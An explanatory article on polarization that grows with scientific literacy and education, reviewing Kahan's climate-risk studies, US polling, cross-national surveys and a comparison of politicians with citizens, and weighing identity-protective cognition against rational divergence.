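# Polarization that grows with expertise and scientific literacy

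## What it means for disagreement to grow with knowledge

Knowledge-linked polarization is a gap between two groups' beliefs that is wider among people who know more or reason better. Researchers have reported it mostly in surveys of Americans. For example, liberals and conservatives who score high on science tests disagree more about climate change than those who score low. The question of whether disagreement grows with knowledge also arises for people who study a disputed subject for a living, including economists, ecologists, and AI researchers who try to estimate catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss.

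### The knowledge-deficit account

The finding surprises many people because they hold some version of the knowledge-deficit account, the view that people reject scientific findings because they know too little science. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) traces its rise to the 1980s, when surveys showed that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science. Scientists and governments were already worried that a more skeptical public would stop paying for research. They could now attribute the skepticism to ignorance and propose to reduce it by teaching people more science.

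If ignorance keeps people away from the scientific answer, as this account holds, then people who know more should be closer to that answer whatever their politics, and therefore closer to each other. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, describe a stronger version, which they call the "science comprehension thesis". On this thesis, people who cannot follow technical evidence fall back on mental shortcuts, such as believing what their group believes. Group membership should then have the least influence on people who are best able to follow the evidence. Kahan and colleagues tested this on climate change and found that the gap between groups was wider among those people, contrary to the thesis.

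The knowledge-deficit account still has some support. Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science had slightly more favorable attitudes to it. After adjustment for age, sex and education, attitudes were 0.08 standard deviations more favorable for each standard deviation of knowledge. For general knowledge and attitudes to science in general, the figure was 0.14. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) later used a survey of about 149,000 people. Their knowledge test was crude (one of its three questions asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine), but they found a positive relation in 143 of 144 countries, with Morocco the exception.

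However, Sturgis and colleagues measured attitudes to science in general, such as whether the work of scientists benefits people. Someone can think well of science and still reject a particular finding. The researchers point to earlier studies of contested topics in which the relation between knowledge and attitudes was zero or negative among conservatives or religious people, but positive in the population as a whole.

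### What the tests measure

"Knowing more" covers several different things, and studies differ in which of them they measure.

Science literacy is knowledge of basic scientific facts and methods, which researchers measure with a short test. A typical item asks whether it is true that "electrons are smaller than atoms". Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults, and 62% answered this item correctly. The eight questions in their test came from school physics and biology, and none dealt with the climate.

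Numeracy is the ability to understand and use quantitative information. Numeracy tests consist of word problems, such as how many even numbers to expect from 1,000 rolls of a fair die. In the same sample, 58% gave the correct answer of 500.

The term "cognitive sophistication" covers numeracy, reflective thinking and openness to contrary evidence. In the best-known question used to measure reflective thinking, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, and only 12% of the sample worked this out. Openness to evidence is harder to test, so researchers ask people how far they agree with statements such as "People should always take into account evidence that goes against their opinions", although a person can agree with this and never do it.

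These measures overlap. Kahan and colleagues counted the bat-and-ball problem as a test of numeracy, while other researchers use it to measure reflection. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, treat even educational attainment and knowledge of a specific topic as indicators of cognitive sophistication.

A short quiz can't measure domain expertise, which is training and research experience in the specific question at issue. Someone could answer every item above correctly without having read a paper on ice sheets. Some evidence also suggests that general and specific knowledge relate differently to attitudes. Allum and colleagues found that general science knowledge had almost no relation to attitudes toward genetically modified food, while knowledge of biology and genetics predicted them considerably better. Even the biology and genetics questions were basic, such as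 whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes. It therefore seems risky to assume that what holds for the scientifically literate public also holds for professionals.

### Three ways a gap can change

A gap that grows with knowledge is a statistical interaction, in which the relation between two things depends on a third. Here the relation between literacy and concern depends on a person's group. Suppose that two groups of equal size rate their concern about a risk from 0 to 10, and that the less literate members average 6 in group A and 4 in group B.

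On the knowledge-deficit account, the more literate members should be closer together:

| Converging | Low literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 7 |
| Group B | 4 | 6 |
| Gap | 2 | 1 |

In the weak form of knowledge-linked polarization, the gap widens with knowledge. Often this happens because one group moves and the other stays flat:

| Weak form | Low literacy | High literacy |
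|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 8 |
| Group B | 4 | 4 |
| Gap | 2 | 4 |

In the strong form, knowledge goes with movement in opposite directions:

| Strong form | Low literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 8 |
| Group B | 4 | 2 |
| Gap | 2 | 6 |

Researchers usually estimate all this with a regression equation:

concern = a + b × literacy + c × group + d × (literacy × group)

Let literacy be 0 for low and 1 for high, and let group be 0 for B and 1 for A. Then *b* is the change in concern from low to high literacy in group B, *b + d* is the corresponding change in group A, and *d* is the interaction, which equals the change in the gap. The value of *d* is −1 in the converging table, 2 in the weak form and 4 in the strong form. A positive *d* is enough for the weak form, but the strong form requires a negative *b* and a positive *b + d*. A study that reports only a significant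 interaction therefore doesn't show which of the two forms it has found.

In the weak form, mean concern across both groups rises from 5 to 6 as literacy rises, even though the gap between them doubles. Both a supporter and a critic of the knowledge-deficit account could cite these numbers. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) reported a similar pattern in real data in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*. More scientifically literate Americans were more likely to accept human evolution overall, but the political gap over evolution was also wider among them. In the strong form, the overall average stays at 5, so a survey that ignored the groups would show no relation between literacy and concern.

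### Is the weak form enough?

Researchers disagree about how much the weak form proves. Drummond and Fischhoff count a significantly wider gap as greater polarization, even if the two groups don't move in opposite directions. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023), in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, think this standard is too low to show that people use their cleverness to defend their side. If they did, the paper argues, the more sophisticated members of each party should hold their party's position more often, and the two lines should slope in opposite directions, whereas a flat line in one group could have many causes.

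Their example is acupuncture. In one of their two American samples, more sophisticated Democrats were more skeptical of it (a correlation of 0.21), while Republicans showed no such relation. In the other sample, more sophisticated Republicans were more skeptical (0.15), and the correlation was close to zero among Democrats. It would be odd to call this political polarization, because the interactions between party and sophistication point in opposite directions and the parties do not disagree about acupuncture in the first place.

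One reply is that a flat line might conceal two effects that cancel out, with knowledge moving people toward the evidence and group loyalty holding them back. Pennycook and colleagues accept that something like this may weaken the effect of sophistication on some issues, but they deny that it shows sophistication making bias worse, and they seem right about that. The weak form is enough to count against the expectation that groups converge as they learn, but it doesn't show that knowledge drives anyone away from the evidence.

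### The competing explanations

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. Kahan and colleagues argue that people might do this because one person's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, but an opinion the group rejects can lose that person the goodwill of friends and coworkers. People with more knowledge and skill would be better at finding support for the group's position and explaining away whatever threatens it. Motivated numeracy is this idea applied to numerical skill, the claim that numerate people use their skill selectively to defend their group's position.

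Rational divergence is growing disagreement between people who each update correctly, but from different priors or with different trust in sources. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Suppose two people both start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and read the same report in favor of a claim. One trusts the source and considers such a report four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and so moves to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The other believes the source would publish the same report whether or not the claim is true, and stays at 50%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and more reports from the same source would increase their disagreement.

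The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. As Tappin and colleagues point out, people's political identities correlate with their earlier beliefs about specific issues and with the information they have already encountered. A partisan who dismisses an unwelcome study may be protecting an identity, or may be weighing the study against a lot of earlier information that contradicts it.

Two simpler explanations require neither motivated reasoning nor Bayesian updating. Informed people may know better what their side believes and so be better able to give the answer that fits, as Drummond and Fischhoff speculate. Uninformed people may also give noisier answers, and their guesses would pull both sides' averages toward the middle of the scale, making the gap between them look small.

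### Polarization, extremity and disagreement with scientists

Polarization between groups is the distance between their average views, and it can grow without anyone holding an extreme view. If one group's average moves from 5 to 6 and the other's from 5 to 4, the groups have polarized, though everyone may still be near the middle of the scale.

Extremity concerns individuals. If half the well-informed members of each group answer 0 and the other half answer 10, their views are very extreme, but the gap between the groups is zero. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study of agricultural biotechnology in which high knowledge went with both very positive and very negative attitudes. In that study, knowledge seemed to predict how strongly people felt but not which side they took. Confidence may play a part in this. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that education might raise people's confidence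 faster than their knowledge, which would push them to more extreme positions on whichever side they already favor.

Disagreement with scientific consensus is measured against what most scientists in the field accept. If members of two parties reject a consensus equally often, the public disagrees with scientists, but the parties are not polarized. An issue can also be controversial without dividing people by group. Americans argue about genetically modified food, but Drummond and Fischhoff found little sign in surveys from 2006 that they split over it by politics or religion. Where experts have no consensus, researchers can still measure the gap between groups and how extreme individuals' views are, but not how far anyone is from an agreed answer.

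### Why a survey correlation cannot show that knowledge causes the gap

Most of the evidence that polarization is linked to knowledge comes from surveys that each person takes only once. These surveys compare more scientifically literate people with less literate ones, but don't track anyone as they become more literate. The people compared also differ in many ways besides their test scores.

Interest in politics could produce both high science scores and partisan answers, since people who follow the news closely may learn more science and also learn where their party stands. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure political engagement and that it could matter. Causation could also run the other way, with people who already hold strong views on an issue reading up on it to argue better. Statistical controls can adjust only for what the survey measured. Drummond and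 Fischhoff adjusted for age, gender and race, among other things, but still call it an open question whether education causes the polarization they found.

Experiments can test the effect of information more directly because the researcher decides who receives it. Pennycook and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by van der Linden and others in which educated partisans began further apart on climate change than less educated ones. The researchers then told participants about the scientific consensus, and acceptance of climate change rose on both sides, regardless of education. The initial gap would have been a poor guide to how educated people responded to new information. However, the experiment tested only a single message, so it does not show how years of scientific education affect disagreement.

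## Climate change among Americans

Surveys in the 2000s already showed that the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change was wider among people with more education. *Education, politics and opinions about climate change* (Hamilton, 2010) analyzed two telephone surveys from 2008, of 541 people in New Hampshire and 1,008 people in five rural Michigan counties. Respondents said whether they thought global warming would pose a serious threat in their lifetime. In Michigan, Democrats with more education were more likely to see a threat, and Republicans with more education were less likely to. In New Hampshire, education had no clear effect on the gap, but the gap was wider among people who said they understood global warming better. Roughly four in ten people in each party saw a threat among those who said they understood it "not very well", compared with 64% of Democrats and 14%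 of Republicans among those who said "very well".

McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, found a similar pattern nationally by pooling ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats, 59% of those without a college degree and 79% of those with one said the effects of global warming had already begun. Among Republicans, the figures were 40% and 45%, so the gap between the parties was 19 points without a degree and 34 points with one. This is the weak form, since Republican graduates were slightly more likely than other Republicans to give the scientific answer. The strong form appeared when respondents were grouped by how well they said they understood global warming. Republicans who said they understood it very well were less likely than other Republicans to think its effects had begun (37% against 44%),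 while Democrats who said so were more likely than other Democrats to think this (79% against 62%).

The strong form also appeared with education on another question. Gallup's *College-Educated Republicans Most Skeptical of Global Warming*, which draws on 6,154 interviews from 2010 to 2015, found that the share of Republicans who thought the seriousness of global warming was "generally exaggerated" rose from 57% of those with a high school education or less to 74% of college graduates. Among Democrats, the share fell from 27% to 15%. The difference in form may come from the wording, because a graduate can accept that warming has begun and still think that people exaggerate its seriousness.

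The surveys did not establish that knowledge was related to the gap, because they did not test what people knew. People who say they understand an issue very well may just be confident. Hamilton cited an earlier analysis of the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, in which people who did better on a science quiz were more concerned about climate change, and this pattern did not differ by politics.

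### The 2012 study

In January 2010, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 adults online and asked how much risk climate change posed to "human health, safety, or prosperity", from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The average answer was 5.7. They also tested science knowledge with eight questions and numeracy with fourteen. They combined the results into one score because the two abilities overlap and their effects would have been hard to separate in a regression.

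The researchers grouped people mainly by "cultural worldview", meaning their preferences about how society should be organized, rather than by party. They measured these preferences on two scales of six statements each. Agreeing that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" raised a person's hierarchy score, and agreeing that "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" raised their individualism score. People in the top half of both scales counted as hierarchical individualists, and people in the bottom half of both as egalitarian communitarians. Anyone high on one scale and low on the other belonged to neither group.

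According to the theory behind the scales, hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry and see environmental warnings as an excuse to restrict them. Egalitarian communitarians already blame commerce and industry for inequality, so they readily believe that both are dangerous. The average member of each group was a fairly moderate independent who leaned Republican or Democratic, but people's climate ratings differed more sharply by worldview than by party and ideology. On a combined measure of climate and nuclear risk, the gap still widened with test scores when the researchers used party and ideology instead of worldview.

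Across the whole sample, concern about climate change had only a weak negative correlation with science literacy (−0.05) and numeracy (−0.09). In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group to which the study belongs, Kahan reported that people who were less concerned answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, while people who were more concerned answered 12.3. Hierarchical individualists did slightly better than egalitarian communitarians on both tests. After adjustment for worldview, the negative relation between scores and concern was no longer statistically significant.

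Average ratings of climate change differed greatly by worldview, at 7.4 among egalitarian communitarians and 3.15 among hierarchical individualists. As test scores increased, concern rose slightly in the first group (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly in the second (−0.12), which is the strong form of knowledge-linked polarization.

### How much the gap widens

The published regression makes it possible to compare the widening with the gap itself. Let *L* be a person's combined test score, *H* hierarchy and *I* individualism, each in standard deviations from the average. Predicted concern, also in standard deviations, is then:

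concern = −0.04*L* − 0.46*H* − 0.30*I* − 0.05*HL* − 0.02*IL*

The predictions for a clear hierarchical individualist (*H* and *I* both at 1) and a clear egalitarian communitarian (both at −1) differ by 1.52 + 0.14*L* standard deviations of concern. One standard deviation was 3.4 points on the 0 to 10 scale, so the gap is about 5.2 points at average literacy and grows by about half a point for each standard deviation of test score.

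Kahan and colleagues asked an identical question about nuclear power, and the same calculation works for it. The table shows predicted ratings for people one standard deviation below and above the average test score, with gaps computed before rounding.

| | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| **Climate change** | | |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 3.5 | 2.7 |
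| Gap | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| **Nuclear power** | | |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Gap | 1.5 | 2.6 |

On climate change, the gap among low scorers is more than four-fifths as large as the gap among high scorers. Adding worldview to the regression raised the share of variation in concern it explained from 1% to 30%, and adding the interactions raised it only to 31%. The interactions were barely jointly significant. In 2010, worldview predicted Americans' views of climate change much better than the science test did.

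The gap on nuclear power also widened by about a point, but it started much smaller, and both groups were less worried at higher scores. This is the weak form of polarization, and it does not fit well with the explanation that Kahan and colleagues favor.

### The argument that conformity pays

Kahan and colleagues begin their case for identity-protective cognition by arguing that being wrong about warming puts a person in no extra danger, because no individual's vote or choice of car measurably affects the climate. This is hard to dispute in most people's case, although a farmer choosing crops or someone buying a house on the coast could lose money by being wrong. But people also have little reason to think about a belief that has no practical consequences. So far, the argument explains why people might be careless in what they believe about the climate, but not why their mistakes would line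 up with their group.

That depends on how much people would lose socially by disagreeing. Kahan and colleagues imagine that coworkers might shun an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask survey respondents who their friends were or what they would lose by disagreeing with them. The loss must vary a lot, and it could be close to zero for someone whose friends never talk about the climate.

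People would also have to know what their peers think, and some evidence suggests that Americans misjudge public opinion on climate policy. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reanalyzes a large US survey in which every group, including Democrats, underestimated how many Americans support climate policies, by about 17% to 42% depending on the group and the policy. People might still judge their own friends' views accurately.

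A further claim is that people unconsciously favor information that suits their group, and that skilled people do so more effectively. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman has suggested something similar. In another post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan quotes a lecture in which Kahneman said that slow, deliberate thinking is often "just the spokesperson" for fast, intuitive thinking.

This step is a claim about motive, which a survey like this one can't test. The researchers recorded a test score and a risk rating, but not what people had read about the climate or how they had weighed it. McCright and Dunlap explain much the same pattern without assuming that people want to fit in. They argue that since the early 1990s, scientists and Democratic leaders have told the public that warming is a serious problem, while Republican leaders and conservative think tanks have disputed it. People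 learn from the leaders and media they trust. If educated people also pay closer attention to these claims, as Hamilton suggests, they would end up further apart.

The timing fits this account well. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether warming had begun grew from 11 points in 2001 to 41 points in 2010, and people's need for their friends' approval presumably didn't grow with it. Kahan could answer that the social meaning of the belief changed. In the first of the two posts, Kahan denies that science literacy causes the conflict and blames the "antagonistic cultural meanings" that climate change has acquired. Political leaders could have helped create those meanings, so the two accounts differ mainly on why people follow their leaders.

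The results only modestly support the claim about skill. Among egalitarian communitarians, the group's position on climate change is also the scientists' position, so the more literate members could be more concerned either because they want to fit in or because they follow the evidence. Only the results for hierarchical individualists can distinguish these explanations, and test scores account for less than 2% of the variation in that group's concern.

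The nuclear result is harder to reconcile with the claim. Egalitarian communitarians tend to regard nuclear power as dangerous. If they used their skill mainly to defend that view, the most skilled among them should have been the most worried, but they were less worried than the less skilled members. Something seems to have moved both groups in the same direction, and familiarity with the evidence is an obvious candidate. Group loyalty might still have limited how far the egalitarian communitarians moved, but so might different prior beliefs about the nuclear industry.

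Kahan and colleagues describe their explanation as provisional and call for experiments to test it. The best-known experiment that followed, on motivated numeracy, used made-up data about gun control.

The last part of the argument is that if everyone forms beliefs in this way, the public will fail to agree on evidence that everyone needs, or will agree too slowly. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the risk-perception commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding another animal. The collective harm seems real if public opinion affects policy, as McCright and Dunlap expect. But it is not evidence for identity protection in particular, because a public divided by trust in different leaders would have just as much trouble agreeing on a climate policy.

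The motive does matter when choosing a remedy. If people reject climate science to keep their friends, explaining the science more clearly won't help much, and Kahan and colleagues recommend using messengers from a variety of cultural groups instead. If people haven't heard from a source they trust that scientists agree, telling them might work.

### What scientists believe and what people believe

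Kahan argues in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that researchers have misread the usual survey questions. People's answers about whether humans are warming the planet may reveal which side they are on rather than what they know. The evidence comes from about 2,000 American adults interviewed in spring 2014. The correlation between their political outlook and their rating of the risk from global warming had a magnitude of 0.65, while the correlation between their party and their position from liberal to conservative was 0.64. The climate question was therefore about as closely tied to people's politics as two openly political questions were to each other.

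The same people took an 18-question test of science literacy, numeracy and reflective thinking. At the average score, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80% chance of saying that humans are the main cause of warming, and a conservative Republican had less than a 20% chance. At one standard deviation above the average, the chances were 90% and 13%. This is the strong form again, although the decline among conservatives was small.

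Kahan then tested knowledge of climate science, and began most of the questions with a phrase such as "Climate scientists believe that" so that a skeptic could give the right answer without endorsing it. Some correct answers were alarming, such as that warming will flood many coastal regions. Others were reassuring, such as that warming will not increase the risk of skin cancer. Someone who attributed every frightening claim to scientists would get the reassuring ones wrong, and someone who dismissed every frightening claim would get the alarming ones wrong.

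The political difference almost disappeared on this test. Scores rose with general science comprehension at the same rate on the left and the right. People who believed in human-caused warming scored no better than people who did not. A conservative Republican with an average score was more than 70% likely to know that scientists expect coastal flooding. Yet the people who scored highest on climate science were also the most divided over whether humans cause warming.

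According to the knowledge-deficit account, skeptics have not learned what scientists have found. If many of them can already report the findings, repeating them will not remove their reason for rejecting them. Because people can know the findings without accepting them, the share of Americans who "believe in" human-caused warming is a poor measure of how much climate science Americans know.

There are two reasons for caution about the test results. First, Kahan chose questions so that neither an alarmed nor a skeptical attitude would lead to a high score, which makes similar scores on the left and right less surprising. Second, most respondents knew little. Only about one in ten people with an average score knew that melting the floating ice at the North Pole would not raise sea levels, and large majorities in both parties wrongly thought scientists expect more skin cancer from global warming.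 Kahan concludes that most people, including those on the right, attributed almost any alarming claim to climate scientists. Conservatives' knowledge therefore consisted mostly of knowing that these scientists are worried.

Even if skeptics know what scientists believe, it is unclear why they disagree. They may be protecting an identity, or they may distrust climate scientists, in which case rational divergence could explain their position. Kahan doubts that distrust is the main reason, because in other surveys people on both sides say that scientists agree with them. But he also suspects that a direct question about scientific consensus measures group loyalty. If so, the surveys are weak evidence about trust as well.

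The wording of such questions affects the answers. In the Gallup interviews from 2010 to 2015, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to say that most scientists believe warming is occurring, and education made little difference to their answers. Hamilton found that politics also predicts some answers to factual questions. In the University of New Hampshire's *Political views trump facts for some on climate change*, Hamilton gives the example of a politically promoted answer about volcanoes.

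Kahan's view of beliefs as badges also leads him to doubt campaigns that publicize the scientific consensus. At least six studies between 2004 and 2013 measured that consensus, and each drew wide press coverage, but Gallup polls found no lasting rise in the belief that humans cause warming. Kahan thinks this counts against experiments in which a single message about the consensus raises acceptance, because they leave out the political fight that surrounds the message in real life. However, opponents of climate policy ran their own campaigns during those years, and nobody knows what opinion would have been without the publicity about the consensus. That publicity may have had some effect, even though the polls show it did not close the gap.

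### The pattern since 2020

The partisan gap over climate change still widens with education. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), a survey of 3,524 adults in March 2026, 63% of Democrats with a high school diploma or less said that warming is mostly due to human activity, compared with 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree. This is the weak form of polarization, because the share among Republicans was about 20% at every level of education. The gap between the parties was roughly 43 points at the lowest level of education and 70 at the highest.

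In the same survey, however, Republicans with postgraduate degrees were much more likely than those with a high school diploma or less to say that the Earth is warming because of natural patterns (48% against 29%). The share who blamed human activity hardly differed between the two groups, so fewer of the most educated must have said that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they weren't sure. In total, about two-thirds of the most educated Republicans accept that the Earth is warming, compared with about half of the least educated.

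So educated Republicans are closer than less educated Republicans to the scientists' view on whether the planet is warming, but not on why. The survey fits two explanations. Educated Republicans may be protecting their identity, since natural warming gives no reason to regulate industry and is easier to defend than no warming at all. Or the evidence may have partly persuaded them, since it is stronger and more visible for the warming than for its cause.

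Education is also associated with different views of climate policy. *5 lessons from 20 years of climate surveys* (Kejriwal and Sun, 2026) analyzed individual answers to Gallup's environmental surveys from 2000 to 2020. More educated Democrats supported carbon taxes and emissions standards more strongly. Education did much less to reduce Republicans' skepticism of such policies, although some educated Republicans who opposed climate regulation supported nuclear power.

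Kejriwal and Sun found that the biggest division among Republicans was by age. In the Pew survey, too, about 40% of Republicans under 30 blamed human activity for warming, compared with 8% of those 65 and older. Because age and education are related, age could hide or exaggerate differences between Republicans with more and less schooling. Income could also distort the comparison. In *Does socioeconomic status moderate the political divide on climate change?*, Ballew, Pearson and colleagues (2020) cite earlier research in which people on the political right were more dismissive if they had higher incomes or more education. Income is not a measure of reasoning skill, so a gap that widens with income needs another explanation, which might also account for part of the education result.

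Pew and Gallup recorded people's education but did not test their science literacy, so these newer results extend the earlier findings on education more directly than they extend the 2012 finding on tested skill. But the pattern does not seem limited to education. Brown and Hamilton (2021) report that researchers have replicated interactions between education and politics for a number of environmental opinions, and that tested science literacy shows a similar pattern.

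## Climate change in other countries and among politicians

The evidence so far comes from Americans, so it can't show whether the gap between left and right widens with education because education helps people defend their side or because of American climate politics. If education generally has this effect, the gap should widen with education wherever the two sides disagree about climate change. If American politics is responsible, the gap should widen less, or not at all, in countries where parties have fought less over the subject.

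A null result in other countries would count against the broader idea that education by itself polarizes political groups, but it would not refute identity-protective cognition. On Kahan's account, people have a reason to protect a belief only once it has become a sign of group membership, and that may not have happened everywhere.

### Ideology and education around the world

People on the right are less convinced about climate change than people on the left in much of the world, but the gap is usually modest. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a study of 60 countries, split the participants in each country at the midpoint of their political views. Belief in climate change averaged 80.7 out of 100 in the more liberal half and 74.2 in the more conservative half. *What shapes cognitions of climate change in Europe* (Welsch, 2022) describes a study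 by Hornsey and others that found right-leaning people significantly more skeptical in only seven of 25 countries. The link between ideology and skepticism was stronger in the United States than in the other 24 countries combined.

*Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs* (Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed, 2020) is the most direct test of whether education widens this gap outside America. The study tested whether the relation between education and climate beliefs depended on a person's politics, and whether the effect of politics varied with the country's level of development, measured by life expectancy, education and income combined. It used three sets of surveys: about 35,000 people in 22 countries from the 2016 European Social Survey, 42,960 people in 45 countries from the World Values Survey of 2005 to 2009, and 3,703 people from Hornsey's 25 countries.

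In all three data sets, the more developed the country, the weaker the link between education and climate belief was on the right compared with the left. The evidence in each was moderate (p = 0.036, 0.016 and 0.011), but the results agree. The researchers also compared countries by carbon emissions per person, using the World Values Survey question on how serious climate change is. In high-emission countries, more educated people on the left rated the problem as more serious (a coefficient of 0.07), while education made no clear difference on the right (0.01). In low-emission countries, more educated people on both sides were more concerned, and the relation was slightly stronger on the right (0.11 against 0.08).

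Czarnek's plain-language account of this work, *Education, political ideology, and climate change beliefs around the world*, reports that education is associated with greater acceptance of climate change in the vast majority of countries. In highly developed countries, this association holds on both the left and the right but is weaker on the right. This is the weak form of knowledge-linked polarization. The strong form, in which educated people on the right are less accepting than uneducated ones, seems to be rare. PsyPost's *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker* (2020) reports that the researchers found it in only a few highly developed countries, such as the United States. In *Education and political views*, they told Science in Poland that it was "mainly confined to the American context". In Poland, acceptance of climate change was related to education but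 hardly to political views.

Even in the United States, Republicans' agreement with scientists does not always fall with education. *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change* compared many US surveys and found that it either stayed level or fell. The United States therefore differs from other countries partly in how often the relation between education and agreement is flat or negative on the right, and partly in how far apart the two sides are to begin with.

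### One European survey, two conclusions

Two studies of data from the 2016 European Social Survey reached opposite conclusions about whether education widens the political gap. Welsch analyzed about 30,000 people in 23 countries and found that the gap was significantly wider among university graduates on four questions, including whether humans cause climate change. *Truth over identity* (2022) used data from 44,378 people in the same survey and reported that polarization was not greatest among the highly educated. More educated people tended to hold stronger climate beliefs whatever their politics (correlations of 0.07 to 0.17).

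The conflict looks smaller in the survey's own units. Welsch's respondents rated the human role in climate change from 1 (entirely natural) to 5 (entirely human). Moving from the far left to the far right lowered the predicted answer by about 0.3 points among people without a degree and about 0.4 among graduates. A regression on 30,000 people can detect a difference of a tenth of a point between the two groups, but few readers would call it a deep division. The difference is also statistically borderline. Its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 1.93, just below the 1.96 or so that the usual two-sided test requires.

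Europeans were also less divided over climate change, so education had less of a gap to widen. In *Truth over identity*, people's political and cultural outlook explained 3.8% of the variation in their climate beliefs, compared with about 30% for worldview in the 2012 American study. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures.

None of these surveys tested science literacy or numeracy, and Welsch knew of no research outside the United States on whether those skills widen the ideological gap over climate change. A degree is a poor measure of them, since a graduate in any subject counts as highly educated. The cross-national results are therefore better evidence about education than about science literacy or numeracy.

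### Politics and trust

If parties and their leaders create the division, it should be larger where they fight more over the climate. *Populist Attitudes, Ideology, and Climate Change Beliefs* (Ladini, 2026) provides some evidence for this from six European countries. Political attitudes were more strongly linked to belief in human-caused climate change in Germany and Sweden than in the other four, and Ladini suggests that the issue is more politicized there. With so few countries, other differences between them could explain this equally well.

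Trust in scientists also varies with politics. In *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, Remsö, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied 10,641 people in 26 countries. Right-leaning people trusted climate scientists less, especially in English-speaking countries. The gap was wider among educated people, but the researchers call this effect small and uncertain. If it is real, differences in trust could lead educated people to diverge rationally, but the effect would not explain why their trust differs.

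Rekker (2025), in *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, looked at trust in more detail, using a survey of 5,306 people in ten European countries. People further to the right had less trust in the statement that human emissions are changing the climate (correlation −0.21). Part of this gap remained after Rekker accounted for trust in environmental science, in science as a whole and in political institutions, so general distrust doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. Something about the climate claim itself also seems to bother people on the right. Rekker adjusted for education but did not test whether the gap grew with it.

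An experiment in the United States, Germany and China suggests that people favor climate information they already agree with. For *Sampling and processing of climate change information and disinformation*, Rahmani Azad, Spampatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,226 people. In each of 15 rounds, participants opened one of two boxes. One always contained a real social media post supporting climate science or climate action, and the other a misleading post against them. In all three countries, participants chose the box that suited their initial beliefs somewhat more often and agreed more with its posts.

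People's concern diverged over the 15 rounds only in the United States, rising among those who often opened the pro-climate box and falling among those who rarely did. This is weaker evidence that the pattern is specific to the United States than it may seem, because the confidence intervals for the two countries overlap considerably. The estimated effect was 0.23 in the United States (0.06 to 0.39) and 0.09 in Germany (−0.03 to 0.21).

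### Politicians and citizens in eight countries

*Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (Kotz, Giese and colleagues, 2026) compared 714 politicians with 18,281 citizens in Australia, Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway. Most of the politicians sat in national parliaments, and the Belgian sample also included regional politicians. Everyone placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and rated their agreement with the statement "Climate change is mostly due to human activity" from 1 to 7.

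Education did not widen the gap between left and right. The interaction between education and political position was almost zero (a standardized coefficient of −0.01, p = 0.529). This conflicts with Czarnek and colleagues' result, since all eight countries are highly developed. However, Kotz and colleagues divided people only into those with and without a university education, which they acknowledge might hide an effect. Welsch's difference between graduates and others would be about 0.15 points on their seven-point scale, which a study could easily miss. Education therefore probably widens the gap in these countries only slightly, if at all. In the American survey from March 2026, by contrast, the gap between the parties was far wider among the most educated.

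Being a politician made a much bigger difference. The standardized slope relating right-wing position to climate belief was −0.53 among politicians and −0.18 among citizens. The table shows predicted ratings for people one standard deviation to the left and right of the average political position.

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.57 |
| Politicians | 6.21 | 4.53 | 1.68 |

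(Kotz and colleagues also give the politicians' gap as 1.32, which does not match their own averages or slope.)

Right-leaning politicians believed less in human-caused climate change than right-leaning citizens, and left-leaning politicians believed in it more than left-leaning citizens. If political involvement is treated as a stand-in for knowledge, this is the strong form of polarization. But about two-thirds of the extra gap among politicians came from the left, where politicians were closer than citizens to the scientists' view. Right-leaning politicians also averaged above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so as a group they leaned toward accepting the human role.

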